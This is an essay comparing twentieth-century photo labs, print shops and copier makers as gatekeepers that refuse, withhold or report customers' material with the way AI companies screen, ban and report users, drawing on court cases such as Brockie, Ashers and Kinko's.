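# Photo Labs and Print Shops as Gatekeepers, and What They Teach About AI Refusal and Reporting

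## What photo labs and print shops saw, and what they could do about it

Photofinishing is the trade of developing and printing other people's film. Few households in the twentieth century had a darkroom, so most people who took photographs handed their film to strangers. Copy shops offered a similar service for paper. Both kinds of shop were gatekeepers, meaning businesses that material must pass through and that can therefore inspect it, refuse it or report it to an authority. Most US reporting laws use the term "film processors" for the businesses and employees that develop film or make prints for customers. The companies behind AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude are now in a comparable position, about a century after film processors, because they can see what their users type and upload.

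### From the roll to the envelope

George Eastman brought photography to amateurs in 1888 with a camera called the Kodak and the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest". The rest was developing and printing the film. A technician loads the exposed film into a machine that carries it through a developer, which brings out the hidden image, then through a stop bath, a fixing bath and a wash, and finally dries it. *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, a 2004 career guide from the US Department of Labor, lists the steps in that order. The result is a negative, a strip of small transparent pictures with light and dark reversed. A second machine shines light through each negative onto light-sensitive paper, which then goes through its own baths to become a print.

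For a long time, the people who developed film worked far from the customer. Until 1954, anyone who used Kodak's colour film had to send it to one of nine Kodak plants, as TIME reported that year. The price of the film included processing. Customers mailed in their rolls and waited two to three weeks, according to *Brief for the United States*, a 1994 Justice Department filing by Bingaman, Wood and colleagues in an antitrust case against Kodak. A 1954 settlement obliged Kodak to license its process to competitors, and by about 1968 Kodak was developing less than 5 per cent of its own film. Drugstores and supermarkets became collection points for big regional laboratories. The person who saw the pictures worked in a plant elsewhere and normally never met the customer, who dealt with a clerk at the counter.

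The minilab, a developing and printing machine small enough for a shop floor, changed that. Bingaman and colleagues date the first American one to 1977. Telesca (1994), the trial judge's opinion in the same case, *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co*, puts their arrival in the early 1980s, which is closer to when the public noticed them. Fromex, a Californian chain, claimed to have opened the first one-hour shop in early 1980. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting color prints back in an hour pace is catching on*, the equipment took about 20 minutes to develop a film and 30 to print it, and a roll of 24 pictures cost $8.95 at Fromex, against $7.61 at a chain where the wait was more than a day. Fromex's founders put their first machine in the shop window, and customers watched the prints come out the way people watch pizza being made, one founder said in TIME's *Fast Photos*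 (1981).

Telesca found that the United States had nearly 22,000 minilabs by 1992, and by 1994 they did about a third of the country's photofinishing. The technician who saw the pictures now often worked a few steps from the customer and might know the customer's name and face.

### Why somebody had to look

A machine that could develop and print by itself still needed a person to watch the results, mainly because of colour. An automatic printer measured the light coming through the whole negative and adjusted the exposure until the picture averaged out to grey. This worked for most scenes, which hold a mixture of colours, but failed when one colour filled the frame. If the subject was a red barn, the printer overcompensated and the print came out too cyan, a greenish blue. The photography course on DOFMaster calls this "subject failure" and explains that minilab operators, who had to notice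 the fault, corrected it using keys for yellow, cyan, magenta and density.

Operators looked at the pictures twice, first examining the negatives to choose the machine's settings and then inspecting the finished prints for defects before putting them in the envelope. Alex Yi, who had owned a one-hour shop in Los Angeles for 23 years, likewise said in the Associated Press' *Old-style film processing led to CA teacher arrest* (2012) that a technician has to check colour and focus, or the customer will not want to pay. At least one person at his shop saw every photograph.

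Technicians saw each picture only briefly. A minilab could process 50 to 60 rolls an hour, by Telesca's figures. At 24 pictures a roll, that is 1,200 to 1,440 pictures, or one every two and a half to three seconds. In that time a technician can spot a green face or something alarming, but can hardly work out the story behind it. Many large firms claimed, according to EBSCO's *Photographic Film Processing* (2023), that their employees could not possibly check the content of the millions of photographs they handled each year. The firms had an interest in saying so, since some states punished a failure to report. Still, their claim is compatible with Yi's, because a technician can look at every print without judging what it shows.

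Employers didn't hire these workers for their judgement of people, either. About 54,000 Americans worked as processing machine operators in 2002. Their median wage was $9.05 an hour, and $7.20 in drugstores and similar shops. A print machine operator's training could last only a few hours. The Department of Labor listed good eyesight, normal colour vision and simple arithmetic among the useful qualifications.

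Copy-shop work is less well documented than photo-lab work. When customers left their originals at the counter, an employee would typically lay the pages on the glass, check the first copy for faint type and crooked edges, and box the set. Over a week, the employee might glimpse court papers, CVs, unpublished novels and medical records. But private text was easier to miss than a private photograph, because a person can check a page for streaks without reading it, and customers who wanted privacy could often use a self-service machine. Employees were most likely to notice things they could recognise at a glance, such as an organisation's letterhead, a published book or a banknote.

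### Serve, refuse, withhold, report

A gatekeeper who has seen something troubling can print it, refuse to print it, report it, or withhold the prints or negatives. Yi's rules covered all but the last, which he did not mention. He printed the nude pictures that customers took of themselves and their spouses, but refused to print more explicit ones. He said he would report pictures of child abuse, though he had never received any.

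| Choice | Who learns of the matter | What a mistake costs the customer | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Only the shop | Nothing; if the material is harmful, somebody else pays | No, once the prints have left the shop |
| Refuse | The shop and the customer | Time, embarrassment, a trip to another shop | Mostly, if another shop will do the job |
| Withhold | The shop, the customer, and anyone the customer complains to | The pictures themselves, since a negative is usually the only original | Yes, until the shop destroys them |
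| Report | The police or another authority, and later perhaps family, employer and press | An investigation, and at worst an arrest or the loss of one's children | Only in part: a prosecutor can drop a case, but people remember it |

The list runs roughly from mild to severe for the customer, but the order is different for a child in the picture. Refusing to print a photograph of abuse keeps the shop from taking part but does nothing for the child, because the customer takes the film elsewhere and no one who could help hears of it. A report at least reaches people who can investigate, and the film processor needs only a suspicion to make one. This is the main argument for reporting, which several US states made a legal duty for film processors. The main argument against reporting too readily is that an investigation is itself harmful, and an innocent family has to go through it before being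 cleared.

A shop may also combine these choices, for example by reporting a customer and withholding the prints. Its staff may first pass the decision to someone more senior. CVS, the drugstore chain, told its technicians to alert the store manager to "inappropriate material", so that a second person looked at it before the company acted.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a shop handles 1,000 envelopes of prints, and five of them contain pictures of abuse. The base rate, which is the share of all screened items that are harmful, is 0.5 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and five in a thousand is probably far too many.) A technician checks all the envelopes and flags 16 as suspect. Four of the 16 contain pictures of abuse. The other 12, which hold innocent pictures such as a toddler in the bath or a rash photographed for a doctor, are false positives. The fifth harmful envelope, which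 the technician let through, is a false negative. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 4 out of 16, or 25 per cent.

This technician judged 987 of the 1,000 envelopes correctly and wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of the innocent ones, yet three out of four flagged customers have done nothing wrong. This happens because the base rate is low. With 995 innocent envelopes and only five harmful ones, even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. If 50 of the 1,000 envelopes were harmful, the same technician would flag about 40 of those and 11 innocent ones, raising precision to nearly 80 per cent with no gain in skill.

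A technician who flags only the clearest cases will trouble fewer innocent customers but miss more abuse. How readily to flag depends on what happens next. If a manager takes a second look and hands over the prints, the 12 innocent customers may never know they were flagged. If the shop calls the police about all 16, 12 innocent households may face an investigation.

### The stages of an AI service

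The technician saw a finished picture incidentally, while checking for a colour cast, whereas an AI service deliberately screens every request. Each request goes to a model that the company has trained to decline certain things, and other programs monitor the traffic for signs of misuse. A photograph records something that has already happened in front of a camera, but a request may be a question, a piece of fiction or a plan, and any harm it points to may never happen.

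Screening starts with an automatic flag. One method, hash matching, compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it can find only images already catalogued. For new material, companies use a classifier, a trained model that estimates whether something belongs to a forbidden category. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each looking for a particular kind of harm. They must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Anthropic also matches uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses both methods, and its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a further tool for detecting CSAM.

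A model can refuse a request whether or not the request is flagged. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to give instructions that could meaningfully enable violence, but still to discuss violence as history or news. Anthropic also has an intermediate step that photo labs lacked. When a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malicious software, the system can give the model extra instructions that change its answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can block the answer altogether. Unlike a customer turned away by a shop, a user may not realise that an answer has been steered.

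In a photo lab, a person saw every print, but at an AI company automated systems scan everything and people see mostly what those systems flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. Reviewers may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for closer study. They have much more context than a lab worker got from looking at a print for three seconds, but they also see much more of the customer's private life.

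If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, the company bans the account. A ban is a refusal of every future job, and it may also be a form of withholding if the user loses access to old conversations. Companies can reverse a ban. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a successful appeal cancels the penalty. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. So about 3 per cent of appeals succeeded, but this is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, because many banned users must have known why they lost their accounts, and some people with a good case will not have bothered to appeal.

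The last stage is a report to an outside authority, and few cases get that far. US companies report CSAM to the CyberTipline, a clearing house run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children; Anthropic sent the center 5,005 pieces of content in the same half-year. For threats of violence, OpenAI says that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but that most of its enforcement stays between the company and the user. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company made just over 200 such referrals in that quarter and gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders can't work out the precision of these referrals without knowing how many of those users posed a real danger.

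## Refusing on taste or conscience: wedding photographs in 1957, a letterhead in 1996

Photo labs and print shops also refused material that was not a police matter, because a manager found it distasteful or an owner thought it sinful. In about 1957, a customer left film at a shop at Broad Street and Allegheny Avenue in North Philadelphia. The pictures showed two men getting married, and as far as anyone knows, the customer never got them.

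### The prints that an employee took home

The wedding took place in what looks like a private apartment, with the blinds and curtains drawn. The Philadelphia Citizen suggests this may have been for fear of discrimination and violence. The men wear suits and flowers, exchange rings, kiss, cut a cake, open gifts and dance among other same-sex couples. The man officiating holds Kahlil Gibran's *The Prophet*, which KYW Newsradio, in *On both coasts, a search for 2 men*, at first took for a Bible.

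The fullest account of what happened at the shop is in Philadelphia Gay News' *Archive looking for Philly gay couple from 1950s ceremony* (2013). Jackie Madarang of Cherry Hill, New Jersey, found the prints among old family pictures and asked her father who the men were. He told her that her late mother had worked at the shop. The manager had a rule against returning pictures he deemed "inappropriate" to customers, but he let the staff do what they liked with them. Madarang's mother had a good memory for faces and kept the wedding prints so that she could slip them to the customers if they returned, but they never did.

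Somebody had already made the prints, so the manager was withholding them rather than refusing to print them. It was also a strange way to guard decency, because he gave pictures he thought unfit to be seen to his employees and kept them only from the people who had posed for them. Elise Chenier, a historian who found the set while researching same-sex unions, told Philadelphia Gay News that losing the record of one's own wedding was "a huge injury".

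The story rests on a daughter's letter, which passes on what her father recalled of his late wife's job more than fifty years earlier. The archives' descriptions differ slightly from the letter and from each other. The larger set, 21 black-and-white prints, is in Los Angeles. According to the guide to that collection, ONE National Gay & Lesbian Archives' *Philadelphia Gay Wedding Photographs, circa 1957* (2017), a lab employee "made and retained an unauthorized copy", so the couple may have received a set of their own. The guide also counts two ceremonies. Yet USC Digital Library's *Philadelphia gay wedding*, the catalogue entry for one of these pictures, describes a set that a photo shop judged inappropriate and never returned. In Philadelphia, William Way LGBT Community Center's *Hollywood Veterans Developing Unscripted Series* describes the drugstore's owner as "allegedly" refusing to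 hand the pictures over. "Allegedly" is fair because, although the family's version is more detailed than the guide's single line and is probably right, nobody has produced a second witness or anything in writing from the shop.

The prints survived by luck. Madarang auctioned them on eBay to two bidders, one of whom suggested giving copies to ONE. In 2014, Rich Wilson gave nine companion prints to the John J. Wilcox, Jr. LGBT Archives at the William Way center.

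Archivists in both cities have looked for the couple since 2013, mostly by asking older gay men. P.J. Palmer, a documentary filmmaker, spent three years searching, and his team several times thought it had found the couple, according to CBS News' *Secret gay wedding photos from 1950s preserved in museum*. Mel Heifetz, a Philadelphian approaching 90, told CBS News he had been to two such weddings in apartments in the city at that time, but he did not recognise these men. By late 2026 nobody had publicly identified them.

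### What labs would not hand back

It is hard to establish how common the manager's rule was, because labs had little reason to publish their rules on nudity and unwritten rules leave few records. The law behind such rules is much better documented.

Under the Comstock Act of 1873 it was a federal crime to mail obscene material, which mattered in a trade where so much film travelled by post. States had their own laws against distributing it. In June 1957, in *Roth v. United States*, the Supreme Court settled on a national test: whether the average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the dominant theme of the material appealed to prurient interest. Judges struggled to apply that test to books. A drugstore manager with a stack of envelopes could hardly do better, and he could avoid the risk altogether by keeping anything doubtful. (Fear of liability has also shaped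 what copy shops will copy.)

*Roth* can't sensibly be read as covering a picture of two men cutting a cake, but officials often treated material about homosexuality more harshly than other material about sex. In February 1957 a federal appeals court upheld the Post Office's refusal to carry an issue of *ONE*, a Los Angeles magazine for gay readers and the source of the archive's name. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 1958, and on the same day it reversed a ban on mailing nudist magazines. A shopkeeper in 1957 could therefore have honestly worried that pictures of men kissing were illegal, but nothing in the Madarang family's account suggests that this one did. The word passed down to the family was "inappropriate", which is a judgement of taste.

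Customers who expected a stranger to look at their pictures could avoid an ordinary photo lab. Polaroid's instant camera, on sale from 1948, produced a print in about a minute without a technician. Amateurs could develop black-and-white film in a bathroom, though colour was harder and Kodak's Kodachrome was impractical at home. Some labs also made discretion a selling point. It is unknown how many people chose these options to avoid a clerk's judgement, since some wanted a quick picture or enjoyed developing film as a hobby. Some later shops, such as Alex Yi's in Los Angeles, were more relaxed about nudity.

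### A letterhead in Toronto

In 1996 Ray Brillinger, president of the Canadian Lesbian and Gay Archives, asked the Toronto company Imaging Excellence to print envelopes, letterhead and business cards. Scott Brockie, the company's president, declined, and Brillinger, unlike the couple in Philadelphia, complained. ChristianWeek's *Printer defends "act of conscience"* reported that Brockie, a Christian who believed homosexuality was contrary to the Bible, said he could not in good conscience produce material that would "promote or celebrate a gay lifestyle".

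Ontario's Human Rights Code forbids businesses to discriminate on grounds that include sexual orientation. The Ontario Human Rights Commission tried to mediate, then investigated, and in September 1998 sent the case to a Board of Inquiry, an independent tribunal. The commission's annual review of cases, *Legal services branch*, describes the board's two rulings. In September 1999 the board found that Brockie had discriminated. An archive has no sexual orientation, but the board held that some organisations are "so imbued with the identity or character of their membership" that the law protects them too. In February 2000 it ruled on Brockie's defence, freedom of religion under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Everyone accepted that an order to print would infringe that freedom, but the board found the infringement justified. It ordered Brockie to serve gay and lesbian customers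 and their organisations, and awarded $5,000 in damages.

Brockie appealed, and in June 2002 the Divisional Court mostly upheld the ruling. It dismissed the archive's complaint, because the board had lacked the power to add the archive as a party, but upheld Brillinger's. Brockie had argued that he objected to promoting a cause and not to anyone's orientation, a distinction the court called "specious". But the court narrowed the order so that he need not print material that could reasonably be considered in direct conflict with the core elements of his beliefs, according to the Ontario Human Rights Commission. Printing letterhead did not come near those core elements. The court placed commercial printing at the "periphery" of religious freedom, and the Commission's *The shadow of the law* contrasts this with the position of clergy asked to marry same-sex couples.

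Xtra Magazine's *Printer must print tame gay stuff* reports that in practice the order covered business cards and blank letterhead but not brochures or posters advocating gay and lesbian causes. The archive's lawyer, David Corbett, pointed out that this limit did not give printers permission to refuse such work. A printer who turned down a brochure might still face a new complaint, and might lose.

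When the court decided whether Brockie had discriminated, it would not let him separate gay people from their cause, yet it separated them when it decided what he had to print. The most natural way to reconcile the two decisions is to ask what the job expresses. Stationery identifies the sender, so a printer who refuses to print it is refusing the customer, whatever reason he gives. A customer uses a poster to argue for something, and a printer can object to the argument while still serving the customer.

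A simpler test, keeping the job the same and changing the customer, gives the wrong answer for the letterhead. Under this test, a shop that would still refuse must be objecting to the content. Brockie would presumably have refused the same stationery if a heterosexual volunteer had ordered it. But the letterhead carried the name of a gay archive, the only customer that would need it, so changing who placed the order can't show whether the objection was to the content or to the customer.

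It therefore matters whether an organisation can share its members' identity, and courts elsewhere have answered that question differently. Hands On Originals, a Kentucky company, declined to print T-shirts for a gay and lesbian organisation's Pride Festival. The state's appeals court ruled for the company because the organisation had no sexual orientation and its representative had never mentioned his own. The Washington Post reprinted the relevant passages. Kentucky's Supreme Court ended the case in 2019 on the narrower ground that only an individual could bring such a claim.

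### A cake and a magazine

In 2014 Gareth Lee asked Ashers, a bakery in Northern Ireland, for a cake iced with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The owners refused because they believed gay marriage was contrary to the Bible. The slogan was plainly a message, but Lee was gay, and the policy it supported would chiefly benefit gay people.

Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal found that Ashers had discriminated by refusing to ice a cake with a message supporting gay marriage. It reasoned that the bakery would have iced "support heterosexual marriage" for the same customer, so it was treating one orientation worse than another. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Gay cake case* reports the court's ruling that a business could offer a service to everyone or to no one, but could not choose among customers on prohibited grounds. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision, finding that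 Ashers would have refused the message supporting gay marriage to any customer, as Human Rights Law Centre's *Bakery's refusal to supply cake with messages supporting gay marriage not discriminatory* explains.

The Supreme Court had the better argument, because in this case it is useful to ask whether the bakery would have refused a different customer. Plenty of heterosexual people supported gay marriage and might have ordered the same cake. UK Human Rights Blog's *Conscience and cake* (2015), written after the first judgment against the bakery, argued that the judge's reasoning would also oblige an atheist printer to produce leaflets calling atheists fools, and a gay designer to make a flyer against sodomy. Few people who sided with Lee would want that. Still, the appeal judges had a point, because a shop that dislikes gay customers can nearly always find a message to object to instead,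 and a rule that protects objections to messages will sometimes protect that shop too.

The Ontario order would probably have exempted Ashers too, since a slogan for gay marriage is much closer to the core of the owners' belief than a letterhead is. It is less clear whether the refusal would have survived a new complaint under the Ontario code, given the court's view of Brockie's distinction.

The second case is about taste and came up in the same week as Xtra's report on Brockie. A printer in Brantford, Ontario, printed one issue of *The Voice*, a monthly for gay readers, then refused to print more. According to the editor, AJ Mahari, the owner objected to particular pages. One had a photograph of an erect penis, illustrating an article on the controversy over gay art. Another had a theatre's advertisement showing a topless woman, and a third had a bar's advertisement with a distorted image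 of two naked bodies.

A printer who accepts no pictures of genitals from anyone is refusing content, while one who accepts them from other magazines is refusing gay customers. The principle is easy, but the facts here were hard to establish. Corbett, who was also advising Mahari, could not tell whether the printer was discriminating or simply prudish. The printer's lawyer answered that his client had published other gay and lesbian material, and Corbett and Mahari wanted proof, which would be in the printer's order book. Like most customers who are turned away, Mahari had seen only one refusal and had nothing to compare it with.

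### Refusals that nobody counted

*The Voice* found another printer for its next edition, and most refusals presumably end that way. The customer is annoyed or humiliated, goes elsewhere and tells nobody who would record it. A mistaken refusal therefore leaves no file, unlike a mistaken report to the police, where the file may eventually show the mistake.

Complaint figures give only a rough idea of how common such refusals were. In 1998–99 sexual orientation featured in 2 per cent of complaints to Ontario's commission, and a third of those, or about one complaint in 150 overall, alleged denial of service, according to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Refusal to print stationery containing the words "gay and lesbian" ruled discriminatory* (2000). Such refusals may have been rare, or few people may have thought them worth a complaint. Of the sixteen grounds in the code, sexual orientation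 had the highest share of complaints about denied service, which slightly favours the second explanation. Even people who ask for help often go no further. About 3,500 people a year contact Northern Ireland's equality body about possible discrimination at work or in services, but only about 10 per cent return for help with a claim, according to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Reflections on Lee v Ashers Baking Company Judgment*.

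Customers who persist after a refusal are unusual. Brillinger had an organisation behind him, and his dispute over a stationery order lasted six years. Brockie's legal fees had reached nearly $100,000 before the court ruled. The men in Philadelphia would have had to explain to a stranger what the pictures showed, when every American state outlawed sodomy.

If the family's account is right, the Philadelphia manager understood what he was looking at, unlike the technician in the invented example of 1,000 envelopes, who misread innocent pictures and flagged them. Looking more carefully would not have helped the couple, because the problem was the manager's standard, and nothing in the business was likely to correct it. A shop may hear from a postal inspector or an angry parent if it hands over an obscene picture, but it usually hears nothing when it keeps a harmless one. A manager who judged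 his rule by the trouble it caused him would therefore have had no reason to think it too strict. An AI company can at least log what its model declines and check a sample for over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests.

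## Refusing to avoid liability: copy shops, copyright and banknotes

A shop that copies a book chapter for a customer can be liable for the copy, even though the customer chose the chapter. Copyright law therefore gave shops a financial reason to refuse work that their staff didn't object to. Two American court cases in the 1990s showed how much money a shop could lose.

### Course packets

By the late 1980s Kinko's had 200 copy shops, typically near colleges, and a service called Professor Publishing. A professor chose the readings for a course, and Kinko's copied them, bound them into a packet and sold it to the students. Eight publishers sued over 12 excerpts in five packets sold at two Manhattan shops. One packet, for a class of three students, had 388 pages from 25 books and cost $24. Another, for a class of 132, included 110 pages of a biography of Lyndon Johnson. Kinko's had not asked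 permission to copy any of the 12 excerpts.

Kinko's main defence was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The statute mentions "multiple copies for classroom use" as a possible example but makes each case depend on four factors. Judge Constance Baker Motley of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York weighed them in *Basic Books, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphics Corp* (1991). The purpose of the copying counted against Kinko's because the company made money from the copies and added nothing to the text, even though students used them to learn. The nature of the works counted in its favour, since courts allow more copying from factual books than from fiction. The amount counted against it because it had copied between 5 and 25 per cent of each book, nearly always including at least one whole chapter. The effect on the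 market also counted against it, because a student with the packet had little reason to buy the book, and if the book was out of print, permission fees might be the only income left.

Motley awarded the publishers $510,000, with $50,000 for each of nine excerpts and $20,000 for each of three where Kinko's had copied less. She chose the sum to deter Kinko's and did not try to measure the publishers' losses. She also found the infringement wilful, partly because of how the company trained its staff. Kinko's gave them a handbook and a video, but no hypothetical cases to learn from. The company's lawyer, who testified about that training, admitted he could not know how an employee would analyse a given job.

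Kinko's employees did not have to settle hard questions of law, because the company had staff whose job was to obtain permissions, and it could have used them. Settling those questions seems a lot to expect of people at a copying counter. Motley herself wrote that a predictable interpretation of fair use "remains elusive", and noted that both Supreme Court cases on the subject had been overturned at each level of review.

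James Smith, who owned the Ann Arbor copy shop Michigan Document Services, thought Motley was wrong. His lawyer told him that copying without permission was "risky". He read up on fair use in a law library, decided to take the risk, and advertised that professors who used his shop need not wait for publishers' permission. Three publishers sued him for copying between 5 and 30 per cent of each of six works, and the trial judge awarded them $5,000 a work. A three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sided with Smith, but the full court ruled against him by eight votes to five in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services, Inc.* (1996).

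The majority relied mostly on the effect on the market for permissions. The three publishers were collecting nearly $500,000 a year in permission fees, which they would lose if every shop copied without paying, as Smith did. Smith called this circular, because publishers lose a fee only if they were entitled to one. The judges answered that the same argument would excuse someone who printed a whole book, and that a market in permissions already existed here. But part of that market existed because other shops had started paying after the Kinko's ruling. If shops pay for permission out of caution, and courts then treat the payments as evidence that permission is necessary, the law can gradually come to require more than it did before.

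The court left open whether students could lawfully have copied the same pages themselves. It held only that a business copying for profit could not "stand in the shoes" of customers who had no profit motive. Chief Judge Boyce Martin, dissenting, saw no practical difference between the shop's copying and the students' own, except that the shop was faster and cheaper. He was right that the same pages reach the same students either way, but publishers can collect fees from a shop much more easily than from thousands of students at photocopiers.

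Smith did win on wilfulness. Because judges were so divided, the majority could not call his belief that the copying was fair use unreasonable, so it cancelled the damages and told the trial court to reconsider them.

By then most of Smith's competitors were paying. EBSCO's *U.S. Courts Restrict Rights to Photocopy Anthologies* describes the Kinko's ruling as requiring copy shops to obtain permissions in advance. The publishers in the Kinko's case took between a week and three months to answer a request. The publisher of Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion*, one of Smith's six books, would have refused permission for a 45-page excerpt because it wanted students to buy the paperback.

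Motley had declined to ban all unlicensed anthologies, since some might be fair use. But a shop that seeks permission for everything, and refuses any job it can't get permission for, applies that ban anyway. The policy suits the shop because its employees no longer need to understand fair use, but professors and students can't get some copies that the law allows.

### Photographs that looked too good

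Photographs were harder to judge than books, because a book normally names its publisher and a photograph may carry no name. The photographer usually owns the copyright, even in a portrait that the sitter has paid for. Olan Mills, a chain of more than 1,000 portrait studios, believed that Linn Photo, a lab in Iowa, was copying its work, so it sent a private investigator to order enlargements of four portraits, each with a copyright notice on the front and the back. Linn made all four. For at least three, the investigator signed the lab's "Permission to Copy Agreement", which said that he owned the photograph and would protect Linn from any liability.

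The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa ruled for the lab in *Olan Mills, Inc. v. Linn Photo Co* (1991). The judge reasoned that Olan Mills had authorised the copying by telling its investigator to sign whatever form he was given. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one in *Olan Mills Inc v. Linn Photo Co* (1994), holding that the lab had infringed and could not use the form as a defence.

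A lab that made a few dollars on an enlargement now risked statutory damages, which normally started at $500 a work. Only photographs registered with the Copyright Office qualified for those damages, and Olan Mills admitted that it generally did not register its portraits. A photographer could therefore have recovered only the actual loss on most portraits, perhaps the price of a reprint. But a clerk could not tell whether a picture was registered, and large chains had more to lose. In a message that McCullagh (2005) circulated as *Walmart won't print your photos if they look too good*, Paul Levy of the consumer group Public Citizen traced the labs' caution to a lawsuit that Kmart had settled for $100,000.

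Digital cameras made the clerk's task harder still. A customer with film could usually show the negative, which was good evidence of a right to the picture. A file on a memory card might have come from the customer's camera, a scanner or a stranger's website, so staff judged it by how the picture looked.

Several customers who were refused prints were preparing for funerals, when families bring in old pictures taken by many different people. In 2005 David Watson ordered prints of photographs of his mother that relatives had taken years before. The photo manager at a Walmart in Charlotte, Michigan, "felt" that three might be professional, including one from 50 years earlier, according to Boing Boing's *Wal-Mart won't print digital photos that look "professional"* (2005). The family in Consumerist's *Walmart Won't Let Family Print Photos Of Dead Relative For Funeral* (2009) could not get all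 the prints they wanted, so they showed the complete set on a digital picture frame.

A third case shows that training staff to recognize professional photos better would not have solved the problem. In Consumerist's *Walmart Spoils Memorial Service Because They Think My Photos Look Too Professional* (2011), a woman named Jessica ordered and paid for pictures for a friend's memorial service. Staff made the prints, then withheld them because they looked professional. The staff were right that a professional had taken the pictures, since the friend had been a professional photographer and so was her husband. But they were wrong to withhold the prints, because the decision depended on whether the owner had agreed, and the husband had e-mailed Jessica the pictures so that she could have them printed.

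The standard was vague even to the people applying it. A customer quoted in ThriftyFun's *Printing Professional Quality Digital Wedding Photos* asked Walmart what made a picture "professional" and was told it was up to the attendant. Plagiarism Today's *Do Your Photos Look Too Good?* argued that cheap cameras and editing software had made it impossible for lab technicians to tell professional photos from amateur ones, and that it was unfair to ask them to police copyright when companies hosting pictures online had no duty to check.

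Walmart eventually seems to have gone to the other extreme. An anonymous employee quoted in PetaPixel's *Walmart Telling Photo Lab Employees NOT to Ask for Proof of Copyright* (2020) said that head office told photo staff in May 2020 to stop asking about copyright. Customers had been abandoning their orders when a copyright message appeared on the kiosk screen. Walmart did not comment, and the old policy was still on its website. If the account is right, Walmart had become more worried about losing sales than about being sued.

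### When a signature should be enough

Walmart had a release form for photographers to sign, but an unknown or dead photographer couldn't sign it. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Sam's Club Won't Print w/o a Release?*, retailers in those cases had the customer sign a statement accepting the legal consequences if the photographer turned up and sued. When one amateur was told that his own pictures looked professional, he filled in a generic form giving himself permission to print them and had it notarised, and the lab accepted it.

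This was more reasonable than it sounds, because he knew whether he had taken the pictures and nothing on them suggested that someone else had. Linn Photo's form was weaker on both points. Customers used it to declare that they owned the photograph, which many people would take to mean the print rather than the copyright. The lab could also see from the notice on the portraits that somebody else probably owned the copyright. Kinko's had a form too, on which professors stated that the copies were a small part of each work and solely for non-commercial use. Motley gave it little weight because Kinko's itself controlled whether and how to seek permission.

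Whether a shop should accept a customer's signed declaration also depends on the harm a lie could cause. A photographer cheated out of a reprint loses a small sum and can sue the person who signed. A declaration should therefore be enough for an unmarked family picture, and a shop that demands a letter from a photographer who worked in the 1950s protects almost nobody. No declaration should be enough for a picture of child abuse, because nobody can consent on the child's behalf and no later payment would repair the harm. Declarations are also little use against counterfeiters, who would willingly sign false ones.

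### Machines that recognise money

Counterfeiting once took skill, but the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) warned the US government that colour copiers let an untrained person faithfully reproduce any document. A Bank of Canada official said in CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* (January 2004) that people now made nearly all of Canada's counterfeit notes on personal computers and ink-jet printers. Shop assistants can't watch people's home printers, so central banks arranged for the equipment itself to block the copying of banknotes.

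Some colour copiers look for a pattern of five small circles. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, first noticed it on euro notes and named it the EURion constellation. On the $20 bill of the time, the circles were the zeros in tiny yellow "20"s scattered over the back, according to Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency*. Image software instead looks for a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the note's artwork, which the American company Digimarc supplies. A program that finds the watermark stops and displays a message that it does not support unauthorised processing of banknotes, as Mitchell explains in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029.

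Its client is the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which had 27 member banks in 2004. The group now has 36 members, according to its *About CBCDG*. Manufacturers adopt the system voluntarily and do not see its inner workings.

Banknotes are unusually easy to screen for. The number of designs is limited, and the organisation that wants them protected also draws them, so it can put a mark in each one before printing it. By contrast, hash matching works only after somebody has found the illegal image, and family snapshots carry no added mark to show a clerk who took them.

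The detector seems to make few mistakes of the kind its designers cared about. *Software Detection of Currency* reports no success in producing a false positive and concludes that the system leaned towards letting notes through. Yet Network World's *No can scan* describes a blocked picture of a note that rippled like a flag, in colours nothing like real money. Both accounts can be true, because the software checks for a protected design, which the picture may well have contained, and not for whether anyone could spend the result. If stopping an innocent user counts as a false positive, then most of the people it stops are probably false positives, because far more people photograph, draw or advertise with money than forge it.

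Jason Sheldon, a British designer, was one of them. He had the Bank of England's written permission to reproduce its notes, which he used in advertisements and album covers, but Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, would not open images of them. Adobe's support staff told him to get special notes from the Bank that would open in Photoshop, but the Bank had never heard of them, according to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004). Adobe directed American users to the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing for images that Photoshop would open, according to a statement kept by EFF, a digital-rights group.

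The law on pictures of money is fairly strict, so some blocked users may have been planning something illegal without knowing it. US rules allow a colour illustration only if it is one-sided and either under three-quarters or over one and a half times the size of the real note. Its maker must also destroy the files after their final use. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* points out that some countries ban any reproduction, while others allow it for particular purposes. Hyperallergic's *What Happens When You Try to Photoshop Money* objects that such differences hardly matter if the software blocks everyone alike.

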